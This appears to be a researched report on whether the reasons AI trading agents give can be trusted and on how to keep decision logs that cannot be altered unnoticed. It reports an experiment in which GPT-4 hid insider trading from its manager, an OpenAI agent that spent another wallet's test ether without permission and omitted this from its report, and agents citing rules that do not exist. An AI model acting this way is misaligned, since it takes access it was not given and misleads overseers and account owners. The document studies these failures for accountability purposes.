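An agent can accurately report the reason for its decision even when that reason is a bad one. Princeton (2026) notes on research by Clifton Green describe language models that forecast stock returns by extending recent ones. The pattern remained with simulated returns, which no model could have memorised. The models justified their forecasts by pointing to recent return trends, so the stated reason matched the measured influence. But the forecasts were poor, because actual returns did not continue the trend, and the models extrapolated more strongly than human forecasters do. The models behaved the same way when the researchers replaced returns with changes in cash flow. They seem to extend any series of numbers they see, so a justification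 that appeals to something special about returns would be only partly right.

How developers arrange the prompt also affects what a model mentions. In tests before DX Terminal Pro opened, the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph, and 3% of reasoning texts cited fees. When the laboratory moved the sentence to the first paragraph, with the same model, wording and market, the share rose to 74%. A reader would have concluded from the earlier texts that the agents barely considered costs, and from the later ones that costs dominated their decisions. The percentages count mentions rather than changed trades, but the laboratory reports that agents with the fee near the top often declined to trade because of it, so some of the extra mentions were probably honest.

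The same caution applies to attempts to fix an agent's explanations. The laboratory's final prompt forbade the agent to cite invented trading rules, but such an instruction may change what the agent writes more than what it does. Finding out whether its behavior has changed requires measuring its trades.

### A trader that lied to its manager

Nothing in MEMEbench suggests that the models meant to mislead anyone, but a 2023 experiment showed that a model could give a false reason while its own reasoning text contained the true one. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a stock trader at a fictional company, under pressure to improve the company's results. GPT-4 received an insider tip about a profitable trade and had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It made the trade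 anyway, and in its reports to its manager it consistently hid the tip and gave other reasons.

In the story, GPT-4 had a private space for reasoning that its manager could not read. In the published examples, the model used this space to weigh the tip and to plan a report that left it out. An investigator with only the trade and the report would have found an ordinary purchase with an ordinary justification, but the reasoning text showed that the report was false.

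The experiment showed that this could happen, but did not measure how often it happens to real customers. The researchers had designed the scenario to tempt the model, no money was at stake, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. However, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) used the same scenario with Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, which also concealed insider trading.

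Researchers in one study tried to detect deception from a model's internal activity. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn which patterns of that activity go with a given behaviour. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary, harmless chats, the probes caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. The researchers still judged the method insufficient as a robust defence. The false alarms alone would be a burden at the scale of a real trading system. If the 1% rate carried over to the 7.5 million model runs in DX Terminal Pro, someone would have to review 75,000 of them.

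### How often models disclose what influenced them

Newer models write long reasoning texts by default, which should give them more opportunity to disclose their reasons. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two such models did so. Each model answered multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it or data that appeared to reveal the grading key. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, the researchers checked whether the model disclosed in its reasoning text that it had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

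A planted hint closely resembles a crypto theft in which a stranger's sentence in the prompt changes what the agent does. If a trading agent behaved like these models, most of its reasoning texts would not mention the sentence that caused the loss. However, the rates may not carry over. Both models are more than a year old, and a model can often answer a multiple-choice question without working through any steps in its reasoning text. Sending funds to a new address usually takes several steps, and a model has to write some of them down or lose track.

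In a later OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues tested whether somebody who reads a model's reasoning text can predict facts about its behaviour, including whether a change to the prompt affected its answer. Their results were more favourable. They found most leading models fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable, and longer reasoning texts were generally easier to monitor. The two studies are compatible because Chen and colleagues required the text to admit to the hint, while a monitor in the OpenAI study could use indirect signs, such as an argument that suddenly turns towards one answer. Indirect signs are useful leads for somebody investigating a loss, but they are much harder to present to a court or an insurer than a plain statement.

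### What the reasoning text revealed about the test funds

In October 2026 OpenAI published an incident report on an agent that had spent somebody else's test ether. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal research model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family, to update a prototype for trading crypto. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* quotes the instruction that caused the trouble, which was to replace placeholder contract addresses with working contracts on Sepolia. Sepolia is a public network where developers test Ethereum programs using ether that has no monetary value, but putting a contract there still requires a fee in that ether. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that OpenAI had supplied no funded wallet and had not given the model permission to spend from accounts it found by itself.

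An OpenAI research model spent another wallet's testnet ether without authorization to deploy smart contracts, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026). The model gained access through a recovery phrase, a list of words from which wallet software calculates private keys. Developers share some phrases publicly for testing, and anyone who knows one can spend whatever its accounts hold. The model wrote a script that derived accounts from common developer phrases, checked the balances of 362 addresses and chose one with enough ether. After deploying the contracts, it reported that it had finished the task but did not mention whose ether it had used.

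On the ledger, this looks like any other deployment. A valid key signed the transactions, so an observer would assume the account's owner deployed the contracts. The search left no public trace because reading a balance is not a transaction.

The reasoning text was far more informative. *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* (Lyon, 2026) reproduces the passages that OpenAI released. When the model found the account, it wrote, "Private key public, funds could be stolen anytime." It then wrote, "But using public known key/funds ethically?" It described such funds as "effectively abandoned/test ETH; Sepolia valueless" and concluded that it could use them.

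A log of the model's commands would have contained the script, the 362 lookups and the choice of account. Only the reasoning text could show that the model had considered whether it was entitled to the funds. Without that text, OpenAI might have concluded that the model had mistaken a shared test account for one it was allowed to use. A model that considers whether it has permission and decides in its own favour has a worse problem than such a mistake, and better labelling of wallets would not fix it.

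OpenAI concluded that the model had relied on its own estimate of the harm instead of asking the account's owner. This goes a little further than the evidence, because it assumes that the model's belief about harm made the difference. The model might have spent the ether anyway and produced any justification it could. In the order Tom's Hardware gives the passages, "We can deploy!" comes before the ethical question. OpenAI could test the stated reason by running the task again on a closed simulation of the main Ethereum network, where the model would believe that the ether had real value. If it then left the account alone, the reason would look genuine. None of the four news reports mentions such a test. Whether or not the reason was genuine, the model raised the issue of permission and spent the funds without getting it.

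Engadget writes that the agent hid what it had done. Tom's Hardware suggests that it may have left this out because it had already justified the spending to itself. Unlike GPT-4's private reasoning in the insider-trading experiment, the released passages contain no plan to conceal anything, so the evidence supports only the claim that the agent left it out. Either way, a customer who read only the final report would not have known that anything was wrong.

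Reasoning text also helps only if someone has access to it and reads it. The incident took place on 26 June, and The Block reports that OpenAI discovered it on 25 September, three months later. Lyon adds that the company now checks all such traffic for signs of misbehaviour and alerts its security staff if a model gains access to the live internet. Outsiders have only a few sentences that OpenAI selected, with one amount redacted and some text cut. Another leading laboratory, Claude's developer Anthropic, tested OpenAI's models in an exchange between the two companies, but could not use any evaluation that depended on the models' private reasoning text.

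### Weighing a stated reason after a loss

The test-funds case and the experiment by Chen and colleagues are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because an agent's mention of an influence is strong evidence that it mattered, while leaving it out is only weak evidence that it didn't. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a stranger's message caused a payment. Suppose also that the agent cites such a message as a reason in 25% of cases where it was the cause, which is the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 1% of cases where it was not (an invented figure). If the reasoning text cites the message, the probability rises to 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.005), or about 96%. If it does not, the probability falls only to 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.495), or about 43%.

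Admissions are strong evidence only because models rarely make them without cause. By the same calculation, the reasons that every trading agent cites are much weaker evidence. If an agent mentions strong volume in 90% of the trades where volume was decisive and in 80% of those where it wasn't (invented figures again), a mention raises the probability that volume was decisive from 50% to only 53%. A company that defends a bad trade by citing the agent's rationale about volume and momentum has therefore shown very little, particularly if its own prompt told the model to name a market signal.

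Reasoning text is most useful on points that somebody can check against other records. A model that writes down a wallet's exact balance has almost certainly read it, and one that writes out a calculation lets others check its arithmetic. In Lobstar Wilde's case, a line equating the 52 million tokens with the new purchase would show that the agent had read its balance and had written down the confusion Pash describes before it made the transfer. That would be much better evidence than his later account, but it would not show that the confusion decided the amount. To show that, Pash would have to give the same model the same prompt many times, with the size of the purchase stated plainly next to the balance, and see whether it stopped sending everything.

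## A full record of 3,505 agents trading real ether

To rerun a disputed decision many times, an investigator needs the exact prompt behind it, which a harness saves only if its developers planned for that. DX Research Group did so in DX Terminal Pro. Its April 2026 study, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, describes a log that links each user's instructions to the prompt, the model's answer and the transaction for all 7.5 million model calls. Such records are rare. Of the ten investment-agent projects selected for *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, five only gave advice or simulated trades. Alpha Arena, a public contest in which AI models trade real money, publishes profits and losses but, as Barton and colleagues point out, no data on the software around the models.

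### The rules of the event

The market ran from 26 February to 18 March 2026 on Base, a network built on Ethereum. Users put ether into 3,505 vaults, one per wallet, and the agents traded 12 new memecoins. They carried out about 300,000 onchain actions, with a total volume of about $20 million. Every agent used the same model, Qwen3-235B, and the laboratory kept the model, prompt template and harness unchanged for all 21 days. Differences between agents therefore came from their users' instructions, their holdings, the state of the market and the randomness in the model's output.

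Fees were 2.3% of each trade and totalled about $460,000 over the event. The organisers periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value, a process they called reaping, and compensated its holders in the leading token.

Users could rewrite their instructions at any time but could not choose a trade. They could also withdraw ether that the agent had not spent on tokens, pause the agent, or order an emergency liquidation. The laboratory, DXRG (2026), described these rules inaccurately in a press release from the second day, telling users both that they could not manually access their vaults and that they could withdraw at any time.

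Barton and colleagues report that only 16.2% of vaults finished in profit and that the median return was 0.492, meaning that the typical vault lost about half its value. Yet users withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited (4,589 of 4,984). The researchers do not reconcile these figures, but they could both be right if large vaults did much better than small ones or if agents left much of the ether untraded.

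### One decision from instruction to settlement

The example in the last column is invented, but it follows the laboratory's published prompt template. FEET was one of the 12 tokens.

| Stage | What the log keeps | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The user's strategy text, with its priority and expiry | High priority: "If FEET falls 20% in a day, buy it with 40% of my ether" |
| Settings | Five sliders, each from 1 to 5, and the hard limits | Trading activity 1; maximum trade 25% of available ether |
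| Prompt | The full text that the model read | FEET down 22% in 24 hours; 1 ether available |
| Reasoning text | The steps the model wrote before its answer | The fall has triggered a high-priority instruction, which outranks the low activity setting |
| Proposed action | One action, its details and a short rationale | Buy FEET with 40% of available ether |
| Check | Whether code outside the model accepted the action | Rejected: above the 25% maximum |
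| Portfolio | The vault's holdings at that moment | 1 ether, no FEET |
| Settlement | The result on the blockchain | None |

Just before each call, the harness read the user's latest slider settings and strategies and inserted them into the template. It also added every token's price, age, volume and number of holders, the vault's balances and average purchase prices, and the agent's recent actions. The template required the model to sort each high-priority instruction into one of four kinds: act now, act when something happens, avoid something, or hold.

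If FEET then doubled, the user would complain that the agent had ignored a clear order. The ledger would show no transaction, just as it would if the agent had never noticed the fall. The log, however, would show that the user's instruction contradicted the user's own limit, that the platform had accepted both without a warning, and that the model had proposed 40% although its prompt stated the maximum. The laboratory classes such contradictions as faults in the mandate and recommends that the interface flag them before the agent starts to trade.

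The sliders and strategies were stored on the public blockchain, so a user could prove what he had asked for without the laboratory's help. The prompts and reasoning texts cannot be verified this way. Each call carried an identifier that pointed to its prompt, but the laboratory controls the database, so outsiders have to trust that nobody has edited it.

A dated copy of the mandate can also show that a rationale is false. In the live system that followed DX Terminal Pro, one agent held 31 of its 32 positions under an instruction that had been deleted, and it still cited that instruction three weeks later. Anyone reading only the rationale would have thought the agent was obeying its user.

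### Finding faults by changing the prompt

Before launch, the laboratory revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks. It tested successive versions on 3,000 saved situations, so that the market, the portfolio and the user's settings stayed the same while the wording changed. It also ran groups of about 2,000 agents over many turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled 4,900 reasoning texts by what seemed to have driven each decision. The laboratory's best-known results come from this testing, not the live event.

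In early versions, 57% of sell decisions cited rules that did not exist, with names such as "Hierarchy rule #2" and "Rule A". The laboratory removed legal-sounding wording, told the model that its earlier decisions were context and not precedent, and forbade it to invent rules or thresholds. The share fell to 3%. Because the study gives one result for all three changes, it is unclear which of them caused the drop.

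Fabrications were more common in the live event than the 3% suggests. Barton and colleagues found them in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later. The prompt didn't change in those weeks, so something else must have caused the improvement, such as different market conditions or users rewriting their strategies. Among decisions not to trade, the rate stayed between 41% and 54%, so a user who asked why an agent hadn't traded during a crash would have had a roughly even chance of getting a made-up reason. If that rate held for all of the roughly 7.2 million calls that produced no transaction, the log contains about three to four million fabricated reasons. The researchers don't define a fabrication for the live figures, and the tests counted only sales, so the live and test figures aren't strictly comparable.

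Moving the fee sentence to the top of the prompt made most reasoning texts mention fees, but it also made many agents unwilling to trade. Fees were the leading reason in 32.5% of decisions not to trade. The laboratory reduced that share to below 10% by stating the fee next to the tokens' typical daily moves of 10% to 50%. Buying and then selling costs about 4.5% in fees, which matters a great deal to an agent that trades all day but is small compared with such moves.

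The model also misapplied numerical guidance. To slow the less active agents down, the laboratory suggested a minimum share of turns in which an agent at each activity setting should do nothing, and the model treated these minimums as targets. Agents on setting 5, meant to be the most active, traded in 8.3% of turns, less often than those on setting 3 (10.7%) or setting 4 (12.9%). Replacing the percentages with comparative wording restored the right order. The study does not give the number of runs behind the three rates. They probably come from one of its larger tests, because its routine comparisons used 60 samples per setting and 10.7% of 60 is not a whole number. With only 60 samples, the 4.6-point gap between settings 4 and 5 would be smaller than its standard error. The corrected setting also worked in the live event, where trading rose from 2.8% of calls at the lowest setting to 16.8%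 at the highest.

A fourth fault would have been hard to find from the trades alone. When the token DOGPANTS was about to be eliminated, its price crashed and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holders were due a payout that could be worth more than the sale. The selling looked like ordinary caution, but the prompts had described the crash before the payout. After the laboratory reversed the order and explained the payout fully, the share of ether that agents in the affected test group invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%.

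Of these four results, those for activity and DOGPANTS measure what agents did with the money, while those for invented rules and fees count what the models wrote.

### Which limits the model could ignore

Users could easily confuse the preferences in the prompt with the hard limits in outside code. The Trade Size slider was only a preference, though it strongly influenced how much agents spent. They used about 2% of their available ether per purchase at setting 1 and about 95% at setting 5. The maximum trade amount, which users could set between 5% and 100%, was a hard limit. A cautious user who chose setting 1 but left the maximum at 100% was still not protected against a large trade.

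Code outside the model also checked that the vault held enough funds, that the token was on the permitted list and that the price had not slipped too far since the model's decision. Purchases of newly launched tokens were capped at 0.01 ether each, a limit that rose every five minutes and was removed after 50 minutes. The agent's software could only submit swaps between permitted tokens, so it could not withdraw funds, change the settings or call other contracts. A model in DX Terminal Pro could therefore lose a vault's funds through bad trades, but it could not send them to a stranger, as Lobstar Wilde did.

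Some rules sounded like hard limits but worked only if the model followed them. For example, the prompt told agents to wait about 40 minutes before buying back a token they had sold. This cooldown is one of the prompt's operating rules and is not in the study's list of outside checks.

Strategy text could also counteract a slider setting. Among agents at the lowest activity setting, those with insistent instructions traded in 3.95% of calls, compared with 1.51% for the others, though they still traded far less than the most active agents. In the successor system, the text often overrode the slider, and agents traded much more often than their users had set. Barton and colleagues warn that users read sliders as commitments. In a dispute, a user could cite the slider and the operator could cite the text, and the record would show that both were in force.

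### Herding among agents that share a model

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought FEET within one hour. In an average hour, the agents together carried out about 600 onchain actions, counting buys and sells of every token. The agents could not message each other, but each purchase raised the volume and momentum figures in the prompts that other agents read next, and those agents bought as well.

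A single vault's record would be misleading here, even if it were complete and accurate. The recorded rationale might be FEET's strong momentum, which was real but came from other agents running the same model on the same template. An investigator would need the rest of the fleet's records to learn this, and no individual user has them.

The laboratory also counted 3,878 sell cascades, which it defined as at least ten vaults selling the same token within ten minutes. If the 300,000 actions had been trades spread evenly over the event, each of the 12 tokens would have seen about eight trades per ten minutes, perhaps four of them sales. With only four tokens left, each would have seen about twelve sales, so ordinary trading would have met the definition. The study gives no such baseline, so the count alone doesn't show unusual selling. One cascade does stand out, in a token called POOPCOIN,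 which agents sold 438 times with a median gap of 9.5 seconds.

As evidence against herding, the laboratory notes that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute windows in which some agents bought a token while others sold it. It correctly concludes that different user settings can produce different behaviour from one model, but the figure does not rule out herding, because a window with 200 purchases and one sale would also count. Barton and colleagues add that the vaults' portfolios became more alike. Their average overlap rose from 0.304 to 0.473 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that increase was unavoidable, because the organisers kept removing tokens and left the agents with fewer to choose from.

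Financial regulators worry about the same pattern on a larger scale. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that AI trading could lead firms to take correlated positions and act alike under stress. The Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), said in her speech *Agents of change* that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate which design choices make agents herd, and is considering "kill switches" that would halt trading across a market. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee returned in November to the risk of many agents responding to similar information.

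A simulation by four economists at the European Central Bank suggests that language models may herd less than simpler programs. According to Mint's *Recall Black Monday?*, two kinds of AI agent had to decide whether to pull money out of a fund. Agents that learned by trial and error tended to stay or withdraw together. Language-model agents formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so only some withdrew. This does not necessarily conflict with the DX Terminal Pro result. As Mint describes it, the simulation depended on guesses about other agents' choices, while DX Terminal Pro's agents saw the effects of other agents' trades every few minutes and could follow them.

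The FEET episode is good evidence that agents on one model and one template can pile into the same asset without communicating. It does not show how much the shared model contributed, because the agents also shared the template, the market figures and the small choice of tokens. The laboratory says that it did not isolate a single cause. Running the saved prompts from that hour through another company's model would help separate the model's effect, although MEMEbench found that models from different companies share at least one bias. The episode is also weak evidence of how agents would affect ordinary markets, where they would trade alongside people and in far larger volumes. It has no bearing on whether trading agents might collude, a concern that *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) attributes to committee member Jonathan Hall.

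### How far to trust the figures

The laboratory that measured DX Terminal Pro also built and promoted it. Outsiders can check the trades on the blockchain, including the rush into FEET, but they can't check the percentages describing the agents' reasoning texts, which come from private logs. In the laboratory's favour, its September paper reports that most users lost money, that its later agents did worse than ordinary traders, and that the laboratory had retracted three of its earlier results.

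A language model produced many of the labels. The researchers compared these labels with overall trading figures but report no comparison with human labels. Random mistakes could not turn 57% into 3%, but a systematic mistake could explain part of the fall. After the ban on named rules, a model might express the same invented rule as a general principle, which is harder for the labelling model to spot.

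The claim of 99.9% settlement success needs the most care, partly because it covers only transactions that had already passed the outside checks. In a hypothetical case where agents proposed 1,000 trades, the code rejected 200, and 799 of the remaining 800 settled, the success rate would be 99.9% even though about a fifth of the proposals had failed. The rate also counts terrible trades as successes if they settle, including one where an agent sold at a loss because of "Rule A". Barton and colleagues acknowledge that the figure comes from a single internal source. The April study gives the same percentage for an unrelated test of whether models could construct a valid swap, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

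The profit comparisons are suggestive at best. In the April study, users who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as users who simply asked the agent to outperform. Users chose their own instructions, and people who specify exits probably know more about trading. The September paper instead compares the concrete group with "the median". If that means the overall rate of 16.2%, then 68% of the concrete group made a profit, which contradicts the April study's statement that the most successful active group reached 41%. The April wording is more believable. The 41% group consisted of 87 owners who used the sliders and strategy forms but never the chat. About 36 of them made a profit, and the researchers singled them out after seeing the results.

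### What the reasoning texts leave open

The log contains nearly everything needed for a test of faithfulness. It has the full prompt for each decision, the model never changed, and Qwen3-235B is open-weight, so anyone with the prompts and enough computing power could run it. But neither paper reports such a test on live trades. Without one, the effect of the reasoning text on each of the 300,000 actions is unknown. The laboratory's rule for its later experiments is to judge them by reconstructed trades and never by what agents write.

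Even that test might not give a user a satisfying answer. In June 2026 the laboratory gave newer models saved situations from the successor system, required them to trade, and repeated each of 280 test cases three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of the cases, and two newer Qwen models each did so in 90% to 95%. The choices that varied performed no worse than the stable ones, since neither group beat chance. DX Terminal Pro's agents ran on an older Qwen model and were allowed not to trade, so their choices may have varied less. But if a model usually picks a different token when given the same prompt again, its rationale cannot fully explain why it bought this one, because the choice also depended on the random sampling of its words.

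## Decision logs that cannot be changed unnoticed

DX Terminal Pro's log is unusually complete, but the laboratory could edit it without anyone outside noticing. *SoK: Security and Privacy of AI Agents for Blockchain* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) found that current systems had no standard framework for recording why an agent made a decision, or for keeping unalterable logs that people could examine after an incident. By October 2026 engineers had drafted several formats for agent logs, but none had become a standard for recording reasons. A useful log must contain the right facts, and outsiders must be able to tell whether anyone has changed them.

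### What a decision record should contain

The table lists roughly the minimum an investigator needs after a disputed payment. The deployer is the person or firm that started the agent and gave it access to funds.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time and running number | When did the agent decide, and is a neighbouring record missing? |
| Agent and deployer | Which program acted, and who set it running? |
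| Mandate version | What had the user told the agent at that moment? |
| Model and prompt version | What would somebody need in order to rerun the decision? |
| Data read, with the source of each passage | What did the agent know, and who supplied it? |
| Balance the agent believed it held | Did it have a wrong picture of its wallet? |
| Reasoning text | What did the model write before it acted? |
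| Proposed action | Which asset, amount and recipient did the model ask for? |
| Checks | Which limits did outside code apply, and with what result? |
| Approver | Did a person approve this amount to this recipient? |
| Transaction identifier | Which ledger entry resulted, if any? |

The log needs a separate field for the balance the agent was acting on, because the ledger records only the true balance. If an agent that held 1 ether acted on a balance of 10, the fault is in its data or memory. If it had the correct balance and spent everything anyway, the fault is in its judgment or mandate.

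The approver field can easily contain worthless evidence of approval. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical agent that emails a document to a press address after a user's account clicks "confirm" in the agent's own chat window. The server that issues permissions has no record of one for that email, so the click shows only that the chat window logged a click. For a payment, the approver should sign the exact amount and recipient with a key that the agent cannot use, although even a signature doesn't show what the person understood. With a fully autonomous agent, the field will usually be empty, so the mandate will be the only evidence of consent. When an agent buys data or computing, Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, would also want to know whether the seller delivered.

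*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that records eight things about each action, from the proposed command to its effects, but deliberately omits the model's reasoning. The paper argues that reasoning text varies between models, raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and may be something the model's provider forbids customers to log. The first two reasons justify restricting access to the text, but not discarding it. In OpenAI's test-funds case, such a recorder would have omitted the text in which the model questioned whether using the funds was ethical. A contractual ban is a stronger reason to omit the text, but a deployer bound by one should at least record that the text is missing and why.

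Separate fields also make facts easier to find. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in an artificial log and looked for the safety check that had evaluated the harmful action. A keyword search of the plain log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the right field returned just that entry. They designed both the failure and the questions, so a real investigation would probably go less smoothly.

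### Linking records with a hash chain

A hash function turns any text into a short number of fixed length. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, but even the slightest change to the input gives an unrelated output. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output.

In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

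h_i = H(record_i || h_{i−1})

Here H is the hash function and || joins two pieces of text end to end. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for preserving evidence of agent runs, traces this old method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

A toy example shows what happens when somebody edits a record. Suppose a user's maximum trade is 500 USDC, but the agent sells 900 USDC for 0.300 ether. To keep the arithmetic short, the toy function hashes one number from each record instead of the whole text. It multiplies that number by 37, adds 11 times the previous record's hash, and takes the remainder after dividing by 997. For the first record, the previous hash is zero.

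After the user complains, the deployer changes the maximum in the first record to 1,000, which makes the trade look permitted.

| Record | Number hashed | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mandate: maximum trade 500 USDC | 500 (edited to 1,000) | 554 | 111 |
| 2. Action: sell 900 USDC for ether | 900 | 511 | 623 |
| 3. Outcome: received 0.300 ether | 300 | 769 | 7 |

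If the deployer changes only the first record, anyone who recomputes its hash gets 111 where the log has 554. To hide the edit, the deployer has to replace all three hashes. The new chain is then consistent, and only someone who had written down the old final hash, 769, could detect the change. With a hash chain, it is therefore enough to guard the final hash instead of every record. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine, uses the same method and has the same limit. Somebody with enough access can rewrite its whole table, and only a hash stored elsewhere will reveal the change.

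With the toy function, changing the maximum to 1,497 would give 554 again, so the edit would not show in the chain. SHA-256 does not have this weakness.

The newest record is the least protected, because no later hash depends on it. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, and the chain alone exposed all but the edit to the final event. It also failed to detect a fork, where an operator keeps two versions of the history and shows each to a different person, in all ten tests, because both versions are valid chains.

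### Proving one record among millions

A user who disputes one trade shouldn't need the whole log to check it. A Merkle tree lets a deployer prove that a single record belongs to a large set. To build the tree, the recorder hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, called the root, remains.

With eight records, a proof for record 3 consists of the hashes of record 4, the pair 1 and 2, and the group 5 to 8. The user hashes record 3, combines it with these three hashes in order, and checks that the result equals the root. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. DX Terminal Pro's 7.5 million model calls fall between 2²² (about 4.2 million) and 2²³ (about 8.4 million), so a proof would need 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. The user would see no other customer's record. According to *Right to History*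 (2026), Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built on Merkle trees, already protects billions of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

The root still has to be stored where the deployer cannot change it. A blockchain is an obvious choice, especially for an agent that already uses one. The deployer puts the 32-byte root in a transaction, and the block's timestamp shows that the records existed by that time. This also exposes a fork, because a second version of the history has a different root. The user has to know in advance which address the official roots will come from, or the deployer could publish two sets from two addresses.

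Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the cost of publishing a root on a test version of Base, the network that DX Terminal Pro used. At the fees they assumed, each publication would cost about $6.89 on Ethereum itself and less than a quarter of a cent on a network like Base. Their figures give the following results for 7.5 million records over 21 days:

| How often the deployer publishes a root | Publications | Cost on a network like Base | Cost on Ethereum itself |
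|---|---|---|---|
| Every 100 records (about every 24 seconds) | 75,000 | $172 | $516,000 |
| Every hour | 504 | $1.16 | $3,470 |

The deployer can still rewrite any record made since the last publication, so publishing every few seconds leaves less time for tampering than publishing every hour. There is little reason to publish only hourly on a network with low fees.

Recording also takes little computing time and storage. The full prototype took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. For 7.5 million events, that is about six minutes of computing and 3.8 gigabytes, although saving every full prompt would take far more space. These measurements come mostly from artificial workloads on one computer, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor before computing time or storage became a good reason not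 to keep such a log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a blockchain is often unnecessary. A notary that both sides agree on beforehand, such as a trusted timestamping service, can do the same job more simply. A public blockchain is most useful to strangers who have no such agreement, including many people who deal with crypto agents.

### False entries and missing ones

A hash protects whatever the recorder wrote, even if it was false. If a harness logs a balance that it never showed to the model, the chain will preserve the false entry. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes anchoring agents' records on a blockchain, adds that outsiders must still trust the operator if the log stays inside the operator's systems.

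A logger separate from the agent can guard against false entries. It can sit between the harness and the model and copy each prompt and answer, so that the record of what the model read doesn't depend on the harness. A second logger in front of the signing key can copy each transaction request. These loggers can't verify that the prices in a prompt were right or that the model's stated reasons were faithful, but together they keep the agent from controlling the record of its own actions.

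It matters who runs the logger. In the draft specification *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), the platform that operates the log signs its entries, so that an agent cannot forge its own trail. Zhao counts a component as independent even if another team in the same firm runs it. That is reasonable when the firm wants to check its own agent, but not when a customer is in a dispute with the firm, because both teams work for the firm.

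Missing entries are harder to find than altered ones. Zhao proves that no analysis of an agent's own log can establish that the agent always obeyed a rule. Suppose an agent made two permitted trades and logged both. If it also made a third trade that broke the user's limit and never logged it, the log would be identical, including every hash and signature, so nobody could use it to tell whether the third trade happened. Zhao assumes only that whoever writes the log can leave things out.

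Zhao also cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into logs. A hash chain over the log that a harness kept about itself flagged none of them, which was predictable given how hash chains work. A log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. That result is more encouraging, but it covers only the cases the researchers had thought of.

When an agent trades on a blockchain, the ledger is a second record that the deployer cannot edit. Ethereum numbers each account's transactions and includes them only in sequence, without gaps. If the ledger shows transactions 41 to 44 from the agent's address but the log has decision records only for 41, 42 and 44, the record for 43 is missing. The agent may have bypassed the logger, the logger may have failed, or somebody else may have used the key. Access records for the key could narrow down the cause.

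Decisions not to trade don't appear on the ledger, so an investigator needs another way to work out how many records there should be. An agent that runs every five minutes should leave 288 records a day, and the model provider's bill shows how many of the agent's calls the provider answered. For trades inside an exchange account, the investigator can check the log against the exchange's records instead of the ledger.

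Zhao recommends fixing the exact claim, the period, the records needed and the decision rule before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose a user claims that a trade in March exceeded the limit, and the deployer claims that none did. The user can prove the claim with one oversized trade and a complete history of the user's limits, while the deployer needs evidence covering every trade. If a required record is lost and no other evidence settles the claim, Zhao would call it "undecidable" rather than a "violation", because a gap in the log does not prove that the agent broke the limit. This is fair as a finding of fact, but it benefits a deployer who loses an incriminating record, unless the liability rules count the loss against the deployer.

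### Records that the deployer withholds

A published root proves that a set of records existed, but nobody can recover the records from it. If a deployer deletes the files or refuses to hand them over, the user has only the 32-byte root and cannot learn from it why the agent acted.

The obvious fix is to give a copy to a third party before any dispute begins. In *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, a draft specification for such an arrangement, Emirdag (2026) argues that evidence must be verifiable without the operator's cooperation to persuade courts and insurers. This custodian should receive each batch when the deployer publishes the batch's root, and should immediately check that the two match. Otherwise the deployer could deposit an incomplete batch and later blame the custodian for the missing records.

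Encryption complicates that check. A deployer that wants to hide its strategy from the custodian will deposit encrypted records, and the custodian can't tell whether they would decrypt into real records or nonsense. The custodian could require the deployer to open a few randomly chosen records from each batch. If 5% of the records in a batch were nonsense, opening 20 would reveal at least one of them about 64% of the time, and opening 60 would do so about 95% of the time, but a single altered record in a large batch would usually go undetected.

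### Keeping strategies and customers private

Decision records can reveal a trading strategy and may also contain customers' instructions and balances. To protect both, a deployer can publish the root today and keep the records secret until the strategy has lost its value, or show them only to an auditor. Whoever sees the records can use the root to check that they are the originals. A deployer could still disclose only the flattering records, each with a valid proof, so the auditor should use the running numbers to identify and request any that are missing.

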